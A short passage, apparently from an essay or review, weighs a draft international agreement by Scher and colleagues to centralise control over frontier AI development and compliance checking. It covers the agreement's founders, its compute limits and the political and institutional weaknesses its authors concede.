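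The draft centralises control over the pace of development and the checking of compliance, and leaves the use of existing kinds of AI mostly to others. It also recruits the two most likely opponents as founders, which Scharpf and Mohr recommended for coalitions that face vetoes. But both governments would have to give up hope of a decisive lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also expect that better training methods could weaken the limits by letting developers build more capable models with fewer calculations. The members would have to authorise a body to lower the limits over time, and that body could make mistakes or come under the influence of the strongest members.
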